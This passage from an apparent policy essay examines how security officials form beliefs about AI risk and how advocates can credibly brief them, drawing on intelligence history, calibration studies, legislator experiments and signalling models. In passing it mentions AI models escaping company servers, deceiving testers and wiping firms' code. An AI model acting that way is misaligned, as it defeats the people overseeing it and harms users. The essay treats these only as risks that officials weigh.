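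Reagan came to see Soviet intentions as less aggressive. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms helped change his mind, as did four summit meetings at which he came to like Gorbachev. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had far less contact with the Soviet leaders and still believed their aims were aggressive after he left office.

In both Cold War cases, US intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions mostly from Soviet forces, and the agencies that thought Moscow was militarily confident also expected it to be more aggressive. In Singer's terms, they based their estimate of intent on their estimate of capability, so an error in capability carried over to intent. Yarhi-Milo notes that their overestimates of Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility. The agencies also attributed Gorbachev's early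 offers largely to the Soviet Union's relative decline, which is the "weakness" reading of restraint.

Yarhi-Milo studied only three cases, and all of them involve a Western democracy judging a dictatorship. The British case provides less evidence about agencies, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs, whose reports she used, rarely discussed German intentions.

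If the pattern holds for AI, a president's impression of Xi Jinping will influence the White House more than an estimate of China's chip stocks, while intelligence agencies will keep focusing on the chips. A 2026 War on the Rocks article urges US intelligence to give leaders' statements more weight as signs of intent, which would bring the agencies' approach closer to the president's. Neither approach would help much in judging an escaped AI model, because there would be no leader to meet or arsenal to photograph.

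### Ninety per cent sure

Officials also tend to be too confident in their judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 of them at the NATO Defense College, the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and in most groups over 90% of those invited took part. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

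When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time averages

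0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were asked to judge. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, so answers to each version were about five points too high on average.

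The same bias could affect estimates about AI. An agency asked whether China is hiding a military AI programme will probably rate that as more likely than an agency asked whether China is keeping its word. The bias may also have helped the advocates, because the Institute for Security and Technology asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control, but not how likely it was to stay under control. Correcting for this by about five points would still leave the median near 28%.

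Friedman's test captured quick reactions to survey questions, and careful analysis may do better. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident. Overconfidence can also be partly corrected. Randomly selected officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

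An official who is certain that people will stay in control of AI, or that China will cheat, is probably overconfident. An advocate may find it easier to persuade such an official to lower their confidence to, say, 70% than to change their mind.

### What the job rewards

An agency's mandate and budget also affect which dangers its officials put first. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) explains that the intelligence agencies divided this year's assessment into homeland threats, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". AI appears beside quantum computing under technological challenges. An accident at an American laboratory doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, and agencies such as the CIA and the NSA mainly watch foreigners. Budgets reinforce this focus on foreign threats. A general who wants money to counter a Chinese weapon can show Congress the weapon,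 but the case for preventing an accident rests on something that hasn't happened and may be another agency's responsibility.

Blame also affects how officials judge a threat. After a foreign attack, Congress looks for missed warnings and calls in the officials who missed them. This rarely happens when the harm is diffuse. RAND lists AI agents that wiped companies' code, systems that made false accusations against people, and chatbots that gave harmful advice. No security official has to answer for this damage, which is spread across many firms and individuals.

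Suppose a foreign attack has a 5% chance of happening this year, and a particular office has an 80% chance of being blamed if it does. The office's risk of blame is then 4%. A serious AI accident is twice as likely, at 10%, but the office would be blamed for it only one time in ten, so the risk of blame is 1%. An official who wanted to avoid blame would spend four times as much effort on the attack, even though the accident is more likely.

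I know of no direct test of this argument for AI, and the historical evidence is mixed.

Yarhi-Milo found that in the late 1970s the military intelligence agencies saw the Soviet Union as expansionist, while the CIA and the State Department's analysts saw it as merely opportunistic. This fits the argument that an agency's job shapes how its officials judge a threat. But Weinberger and Vance both defended their views long after they left their departments, and in the 1930s Britain's Foreign Office was more alarmed about Germany than the military chiefs were. An agency's job may shape its priorities more than it shapes its head's beliefs. That would help explain why the Pentagon's strategy puts speed first even though so many security specialists worry about losing control of AI.

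### Institutions that do plan for accidents

Security institutions can take unintended dangers seriously. Since 1968 the Pentagon has required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion stay below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million if the warhead is in an accident. US intelligence agencies warned in their 2019 annual assessment that the country remained vulnerable to a large pandemic, but the warning didn't ensure that it was prepared for COVID-19 the following year.

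Conventional weapons have a similar history. CNAS recounts in *Off Target* that a software error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. Such failures led to decades of investment in testing. The military owned these weapons and the people killed were on its own side, so the problem was clearly its responsibility. Responsibility is less clear when a commercial model escapes from a company's servers.

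Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to plan for the worst that AI might bring. They argue that past administrations could see many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for their most difficult forms. President Biden, for instance, wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia so he could concentrate on China, but Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials can plan for such outcomes without agreeing on a forecast. Chorev and Predd think that both optimists and pessimists about AI's progress need strategies they can adapt quickly, and that ideas that look unnecessary today may seem obvious in hindsight.

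Their historical examples are an attack, a wave of revolutions and an invasion, all of which began abroad. These examples show that governments get surprised, but they are weaker evidence that security institutions will plan for a failure inside an American company.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) deals with that problem by describing an accident as a setback in the race. It compares a possible AI disaster with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades, and recommends contingency plans and regular exercises. Canada tried something similar on a small scale in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start work immediately on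 the most challenging scenarios.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do, and for moving away from probabilities when they plan for the worst. One warning comes from 2002, when US analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better if they had weighed the rival explanations side by side.

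"Assume the worst" also doesn't specify which threat it applies to. An official who applies it to AI models will want to slow AI development, while one who applies it to Beijing will want to speed it up.

### What gets through

Security institutions most readily accept misuse of AI by a rival state as a threat, because it involves an enemy, a capability that agencies can track and an office that will be held responsible. They accept terrorist use of AI as a threat when there is evidence that a model gives amateurs skills they lack. Weapons testing can bring failures in the military's own AI to their attention, although Hegseth's orders to remove delays may make this less likely.

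Loss of control partly fits the way security institutions judge threats. CNAS notes in *Off Target* that many of the same tools can detect both a model that an enemy has tampered with and one that has learned the wrong goal in training. An official who funds protection against Chinese sabotage therefore also gets some protection against misalignment, whether or not they believe misalignment is a risk. The overlap isn't complete, since misalignment may get worse as models become more capable.

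The process mostly filters out harms that build up slowly, such as people gradually ceding agency to AI, because no single decision looks like an attack and there is no one to deter. It also tends to miss the danger of the AI race itself, because an analyst who applies Singer's formula to other countries never has to assess whether their own government is moving too fast.

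## Which kinds of information change what officials attend to and believe

Researchers have tested which information affects individual policymakers by randomly varying what they receive. Most of these experiments were about subjects like housing or veterans' benefits, but one was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021.

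The email had six versions. Each contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. Each also presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every version invited the legislator to a webinar.

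Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective because the gap is small. They also found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones with legislators of both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to respond.

"Engagement" here means that somebody in the office clicked a link, or registered for or attended the webinar. This measures attention, the first of the four stages of influence, but doesn't show what the legislator came to believe. The percentages are relative. If 3 offices in 100 had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would raise that to about 4 in 100.

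The result for ethics is still surprising, because advocates are often told to talk about competition with China. But state legislators deal with policing and consumer protection and have no responsibility for defence, so a wrongful arrest is more relevant to their work than to a general's. The experiment also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the two parties might respond less similarly today. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and ask whether that will last.

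### Policymakers do update on evidence

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) measured beliefs directly in a national survey of local and state policymakers. Some respondents first read what experts had concluded about a policy dispute, for example that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, while others did not. Both groups then estimated what share of experts held that view and said whether they supported the policy.

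Lee chose three disputes so that the expert finding would sometimes suit Democrats and sometimes Republicans. In both cases, policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not test a new group of officials.

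Lee's respondents read about questions on which experts had reached a conclusion. An advocate could truthfully report an expert conclusion on some questions about AI risk, such as whether current models ever deceive their users, but not on whether AI will escape human control, because experts disagree about that.

Officials may also do worse when they have to interpret the evidence themselves. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments on staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff showed confirmation bias, reading evidence in ways that fitted their ideology. They also responded differently to the same outcomes when these were presented as losses rather than gains. Numbers are probably easier to misread than a plain statement of what experts think, which might explain why Lee's results are more encouraging.

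### How far a belief should move

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared people's reactions to evidence with a mathematical standard. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents estimated how much a hypothetical aid programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes. They then saw results from two invented studies and gave a new estimate.

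The standard is Bayes' rule, which for this kind of problem works out as

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate),

where *k* is the share of the gap that the person should close:

*k* = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study result).

Variance measures uncertainty. Someone who is very sure of their old estimate should have a *k* near 0 and hardly change it, while someone with little idea should have a *k* near 1 and mostly adopt the study's result.

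Suppose an official thinks that an AI tool makes serious errors in 10% of its intelligence summaries, and a test finds them in 30%. If the official's estimate and the test are equally uncertain, *k* is 0.5 and the official should move to 20%. If the official is overconfident and sets a margin of error half as wide, the variance is a quarter of what it was, *k* falls to 0.2, and the official moves only to 14%. The official has weighed the test fairly, but was too sure of the 10% to begin with. Friedman's tests at military colleges suggest that such overconfidence is common among security officials.

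Government policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment were more confident in their first estimates than researchers were, though they knew less about the programmes. They still tended to revise their estimates further towards the new results than the other groups did.

Vivalt and Coville found different biases. Respondents gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to worse ones. In one of the main analyses, good news raised *k* by 0.17. The difference shrank to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only people whose *k* was between 0 and 1, so its size is uncertain. Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a study was, although the evidence for this is less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical respondent would overestimate a programme's effect by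 about 9%, and the range in which the respondent expected to find the true effect would be 31% too narrow.

People who work on aid programmes generally want them to succeed. A Pentagon official ordered to field AI quickly presumably also wants its tests to go well, and might give a good result more weight than a bad one. This extrapolates from schools to weapons, but the motive is similar.

Respondents in the experiment took more account of precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. "The model did this in 40 of 400 attempts" may therefore convey the precision of a test result better than "10%, plus or minus 3 points". In another part of the survey, 308 respondents divided up real aid money, knowing that one person's choices would take effect. Those who saw imprecise results gave the programme 8.4 percentage points less and further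 research 5.7 points more. Officials who see alarming but uncertain evidence about AI may likewise fund more research instead of adopting the restriction an advocate wanted.

### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

The best evidence that a briefing can change what a policymaker does comes from a state legislature in the American South. In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked there as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly assigned four to each of 76 legislators. All 76 agreed to meet with him, typically for about 15 minutes of discussion and a one-page summary of each bill.

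In *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they were briefed and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, so this is stronger evidence of influence than a click.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing mentioned. The sponsor fixed the error before the vote, and 93% of the legislators who had not heard about the bill from Zelizer voted for it. Among those who had heard about it from him, support was about 17 percentage points lower. This suggests that legislators responded to the content of the briefing and not just to a friendly visit. Zelizer warns against reading too much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards.

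In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) finds that the briefings won over legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey were mostly specialists who already worried about AI. If Zelizer's result applies to them, a briefing could turn some of that worry into action, but it would have much less effect on an official who thinks the subject is a distraction.

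Information also spread between colleagues. Zelizer returned in 2016 and studied legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that the effect on them was about 60% as large as the effect on the person he briefed. Zelizer thinks much of this happened through the legislators' assistants, who sat in the same room and talked all day.

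AI is a harder subject than veterans' benefits, which hardly anyone opposes. Zelizer expects less spillover on contested issues, because legislators already know more about them. He also worked for a group that the legislators trusted, an advantage that an outside campaigner may not have. And a bill that gains cosponsors may still not become law. One of his bills, which would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer, was popular but failed. It would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year.

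### Would security officials react the same way?

None of the people in these experiments took part as security officials. One reason to think the results might still apply to officials is a study by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens and compared how much each treatment changed the two groups' answers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7%, showed a statistically significant difference, and that this result survived many robustness tests.

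Kertzer also found that elites and citizens hold similar views on foreign policy once he accounts for demographics. His abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to who the elites are rather than to their expertise. So we shouldn't assume that expertise makes officials immune to an argument.

But failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none, particularly when few elites take part. Imagine an experiment on 200 officials and 2,000 citizens, with half of each group receiving a message and about half of people agreeing with some statement. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' reactions would be

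√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100 + 0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.074.

A difference has to be roughly twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, which here means about 15 percentage points. If the message moved citizens by 12 points and officials by only 2, the researchers would usually fail to detect that 10-point difference. Kertzer's analysis is good evidence against the idea that elites differ fundamentally from ordinary citizens. But it can't be used to estimate how much a particular briefing on AI would move a particular group of officials, and a survey experiment doesn't reproduce the pressures of a government job.

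Officials who read classified reports may be surer of their views and so give less weight to an outsider's evidence. This effect is probably stronger for claims about China than for claims about American AI models. The government has little capacity to test those models itself, so an outsider with good test results may know more about them than officials do.

An official's job also affects whether they can act on a new belief. A state legislator can cosponsor a bill on their own, but a Pentagon programme manager who becomes worried about a system needs the support of superiors who are under orders to move fast, so the manager might change their mind completely without anyone outside the office noticing.

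Security officials in the executive branch also have no constituents who can write to them in large numbers or vote them out. Lee argues that elected officials may try to interpret evidence accurately because mistakes can harm the people they represent. Military officers have a similar reason, since their mistakes can get soldiers killed. The results from state legislatures should apply best to members of Congress on defence and intelligence committees, who face voters and have to take positions on many bills they haven't had time to study.

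Friedman's two-minute lesson on overconfidence improved officials' probability estimates. This is a little direct evidence that brief written information can change how officials think, at least on a test where no one's budget or career is at stake.

### ControlAI's briefings

Leticia García Martínez, policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, held 140 introductory meetings to brief British parliamentarians or their staff on AI risk between September 2024 and February 2026. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she met the parliamentarians themselves in 126 of these. Of the 140 meetings, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

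ControlAI asked them to sign a public statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It warns that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

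They were wrong. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. One of them, writing as lgonza, and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it was among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers. They disclose that ControlAI staff helped found their group and commented on a draft.

The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, eleven MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

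ControlAI plainly got attention, and the signatures are public commitments. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also takes credit for sparking the Lords debates and for hearings in the Canadian Parliament. This is plausible, given how closely the group's staff worked with the lawmakers involved. But García Martínez acknowledges other causes, including a flood of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, and the campaign had no control group to separate their effects from its own.

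Zelizer's control group showed that about 60% of the cosponsorships that followed his briefings would have happened anyway. Without it, he might have credited the briefings with all of them. Lgonza and a co-author report that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed the statement after meeting ControlAI, but we don't know how many would have signed if ControlAI had only sent it to them. Politicians who agree to meet a group that warns about extinction are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues already.

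The signatures are also an imperfect measure of belief. In the statement's first sentence, the signatories report what other people have said, and in the last they ask the government to do something it had already promised. A parliamentarian who wanted tougher rules for technology companies could sign without expecting AI to threaten anyone's survival.

ControlAI could learn more by inviting a random half of the lawmakers it has not yet contacted to a briefing, sending the other half only the statement, and then comparing the two halves, including those who refused to meet. The United States would be a good place to try this. In about nine months, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Without random assignment, it would be very hard to separate the effect of those meetings from that of other events, such as the warnings from Anthropic insiders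 that alarmed Congress in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

### Which premises a message would have to change

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to measure how the extinction argument itself affects people's beliefs. They surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026 before and after an event where Soares presented the case and Kestin raised objections. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

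These were members of the public who chose to attend, and there was no control group. Estimates rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The group is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because experts have already heard the main arguments. An advocate's standard briefing may therefore work best on officials who rarely deal with AI, the group largely missing from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

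To persuade people who already know the arguments, it helps to know where they disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind them, from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models then compared optimists with pessimists. Koçak and colleagues counted a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after an optimist and a pessimist had settled their other differences. One pair they examined was Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely.

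| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Example from LeCun and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | Could many good AI systems make one system's failure recoverable? |
| Forecast | 25.7% | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? |
| Current fact | 19.0% | Does the history of countermeasures apply to failures that can't be undone? |
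| Value | 11.1% | None, since both consider extinction unacceptable |

Disagreements about definitions made up the rest. Factual claims made up almost 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also cite another project in which opposing experts worked together for months and likewise disagreed mainly over causes and forecasts.

The study covers podcast guests rather than security officials. The guests were arguing about whether AI is dangerous, and values could matter more in arguments about whether the United States should slow down. The method also captures only public statements and uses language models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated.

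Even so, the finding is consistent with the earlier example of the hypothetical official, who disagreed with the advocate about what slowing down would achieve. Evidence about what a few extra months of safety work would fix, or whether inspectors could catch China cheating, would be more likely to change that official's mind than another report of a model deceiving its testers.

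## Why officials discount advocates whose aims differ from theirs

Officials can seldom check the evidence they are given about what a slowdown would achieve. If the person presenting it wants a stronger response to AI risk than the officials do, they have a reason to discount it, even if that person is honest.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information gets through when the sender's aims differ from the receiver's. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message and the receiver can't verify it, so economists call it "cheap talk".

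In a simple version for AI, the true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the advocate knows the number. The official wants a response equal to the risk, while the advocate wants one larger by an amount *b*. This *b* measures how far apart their aims are, not whose are better.

### Why exaggeration destroys information

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the official believes whatever the advocate reports. When the true risk is 0.3, the advocate wants a response of 0.4 and so reports a risk of 0.4. The official notices the pattern and starts subtracting 0.1. The advocate then has to report 0.5 to get the same response, the official starts subtracting 0.2, and so on. The advocate would have a reason to inflate any exact figure the official would believe. This also hurts honest advocates, because the official can't tell an honest 0.3 from an inflated one.

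Rough categories can survive. The advocate can send *N* distinguishable messages only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the advocate can credibly report only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. An official who hears "low" knows that the risk is between 0 and 0.3 and responds with the midpoint, 0.15. An official who hears "high" responds with 0.65.

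An advocate who knows that the risk is 0.25 wants a response of 0.35. The advocate would exaggerate slightly if possible, but the only other option is to report "high", which would produce a response of 0.65. Reporting "low" produces 0.15, which is closer to 0.35, so the advocate truthfully reports "low". At a risk of exactly 0.3, the advocate wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so 0.3 is the cutoff between reporting "low" and "high".

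| Gap in aims (*b*) | Distinguishable messages | Dividing lines | Official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0.083 |

In the bottom row the official does no better than by guessing 0.5 every time.

The categories get wider towards the top of the scale. When *b* is 0.05, the highest one runs from 0.47 to 1. The official can tell a negligible risk from a modest one but not a serious risk from a catastrophic one, which is the distinction many AI advocates most want to convey.

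Advocates also lose from this, and would be better off if they were unable to exaggerate. When *b* is 0.1, the official's response differs from what the advocate wants by an average squared error of 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the official knew the truth.

The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true risk from AI and officials don't know exactly how far an advocate's aims differ from theirs. Crawford and Sobel also conclude more generally that talk conveys more information when the two sides' aims are more alike.

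### Evidence that officials can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. When evidence can be checked, even withholding it can be difficult. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps people make pathogens and gives it a score of 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the most dangerous. A company that wants the government to leave it alone will publish a 1. If it publishes nothing, officials will assume a 2 or a 3, so a company with a 2 is better off publishing that too, and officials can then infer that a company that publishes nothing has a 3.

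This works only if officials know that the company ran the test. If they don't, a company with a bad result can keep quiet, and officials can't tell it apart from companies that never ran the test. Officials must also be able to verify the score, and respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that the government mostly can't.

An advocate whose motives officials distrust can give government staff the whole test behind a claim, including the questions, scoring and records, so that they can repeat it. If they get the same result, the advocate's motives no longer matter much. But no one can test whether China would match an American slowdown, so on questions like that officials still have to decide whom to trust.

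### Tests with a design fixed in advance

An advocate who can't lie about a result can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report honestly whatever an investigation finds but decides how to investigate. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to at least 50%.

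The same arithmetic applies to AI. Imagine 100 models, of which 30 are dangerous. An official who can't tell which they are will restrict a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. Without a test, the official restricts none of them, and with a perfect test, 30. The advocate, who wants as many restrictions as possible, can do better with a test that flags all 30 dangerous models and also 30 of the 70 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is then

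0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

which is just enough, so the official restricts 60 models.

The official interprets every test result correctly but gains nothing from the test. Leaving every model alone would have been right for the 70 safe ones. With the test, the official is right about the 30 dangerous models and the 40 safe ones that pass, which is also 70.

If the official refused to act on anything below 75%, the advocate could flag at most 10 safe models. The official would then restrict 40 models and get 90 of the 100 decisions right. So officials benefit from being hard to persuade, as long as they still refuse to act on a result of 60%.

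The advocate must commit to a test's design before seeing any results. If an advocate can rerun the test until it gives the desired answer, or publish only the alarming runs, the results are no more credible than the advocate's word. Kamenica (2019) adds that this theory applies to decision-makers who understand how the information was produced. Many senior officials lack the technical knowledge to understand this.

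Officials may also suspect that someone has pressured the testers, a problem that *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a funder dictates the result and always dictates "dangerous". The official should then expect 64 flags per 100 models instead of 60, and only 30 of the flagged models will be dangerous. A flag now means a 47% chance of danger, so the official restricts nothing. With the same suspicion but a perfect test, a flag would still mean an 81% chance. Advocates whose independence is in doubt therefore need more accurate tests than other advocates do.

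Testing has another advantage, which is that people who disagree can both favor it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose an advocate thinks a model is 60% likely to be dangerous, an official thinks 10%, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. On average, the advocate expects the test to raise the official's estimate to about 18%, while the official expects it to lower the advocate's to about 42%. They can agree to run the test without agreeing on anything else except its 80% accuracy.

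### Warnings from people who usually want speed

Officials can also learn from advisers whose bias they know. Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that a rational decision-maker may benefit from consulting people who share their leanings. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way a neutral adviser's can't.

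Suppose an official under orders to field AI quickly thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system is unsafe, and will hold it back only if that rises above 80%. A neutral adviser judges safe and unsafe systems correctly 80% of the time. A hawkish adviser almost always wants to go ahead, and objects to only 40% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones.

| | Chance the system is unsafe after an objection | Official's decision |
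|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% | Field it |
| Hawkish adviser | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.014) = 90% | Hold it back |

The neutral adviser objects to twice as many of the unsafe systems as the AI enthusiast does, but can never change the official's decision, so the official has no reason to ask. A Pentagon official who listens only to AI enthusiasts may therefore be acting sensibly. The drawback is that the enthusiast keeps quiet about 60% of the unsafe systems.

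If an advocacy group raises the alarm about almost every new model, officials learn little from its next alarm, but they would learn a lot if it said a frightening story was overblown. Saying so when the evidence supports it may be one of the easiest ways for an advocate to become more credible.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) studies a similar effect in arms control, where people say that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with communist China. It uses a mathematical model and compares four nuclear arms agreements. A very dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the other side cheats, so senators can't infer from the president's signature that a treaty is safe. They look to a well-informed hawk in Congress instead. During the 1979 debate on the SALT II treaty, one senator complained that the subject hurt his head, so "you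 look around for somebody you can trust".

In 1979 Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a reputation for knowing about defence, offered to support the SALT II arms control treaty if President Carter raised military spending. Carter had proposed a 3% increase after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5%. Carter announced about 4% on December 12. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty. In 2010 Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. A similar treaty signed by George W. Bush had passed 94 to 0.

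Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain that a hawk's endorsement of a treaty can persuade other senators even if the hawk received something in return. An informed hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty, so other senators can learn about the treaty's safety from how much the hawk received. This suggests that a respected member of the armed services committees could make a coordinated AI slowdown acceptable to colleagues, but would probably want something for the military in return.

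*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) used survey experiments to test the hawk's advantage. In one experiment (summarised in Mattes and Weeks 2018), 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. Some read that the president was known as a hawk, others that he was known as a dove. When he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises instead of keeping to the existing policy, disapproval rose by 35 percentage points for the dove but only 12 for the hawk. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it. The president's approval rose only when a hawk made the gesture and China responded in a friendly way.

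The experiment measured whether ordinary citizens approved of a president, not whether security officials believed an adviser. The treaty cases are more relevant, since they involve senators and defence policy, but there are only four of them, and the treaties and presidents also differed in other ways. The reputation that helps a hawk at home may also be a disadvantage abroad, because a rival government could suspect a trick when a known hawk suddenly offers restraint.

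### Who carries the warnings

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice-chair. Other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its 2021 final report, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and called for far more federal spending on AI. Technology companies stood to gain from that spending, so officials had a reason to discount the commission's advice.

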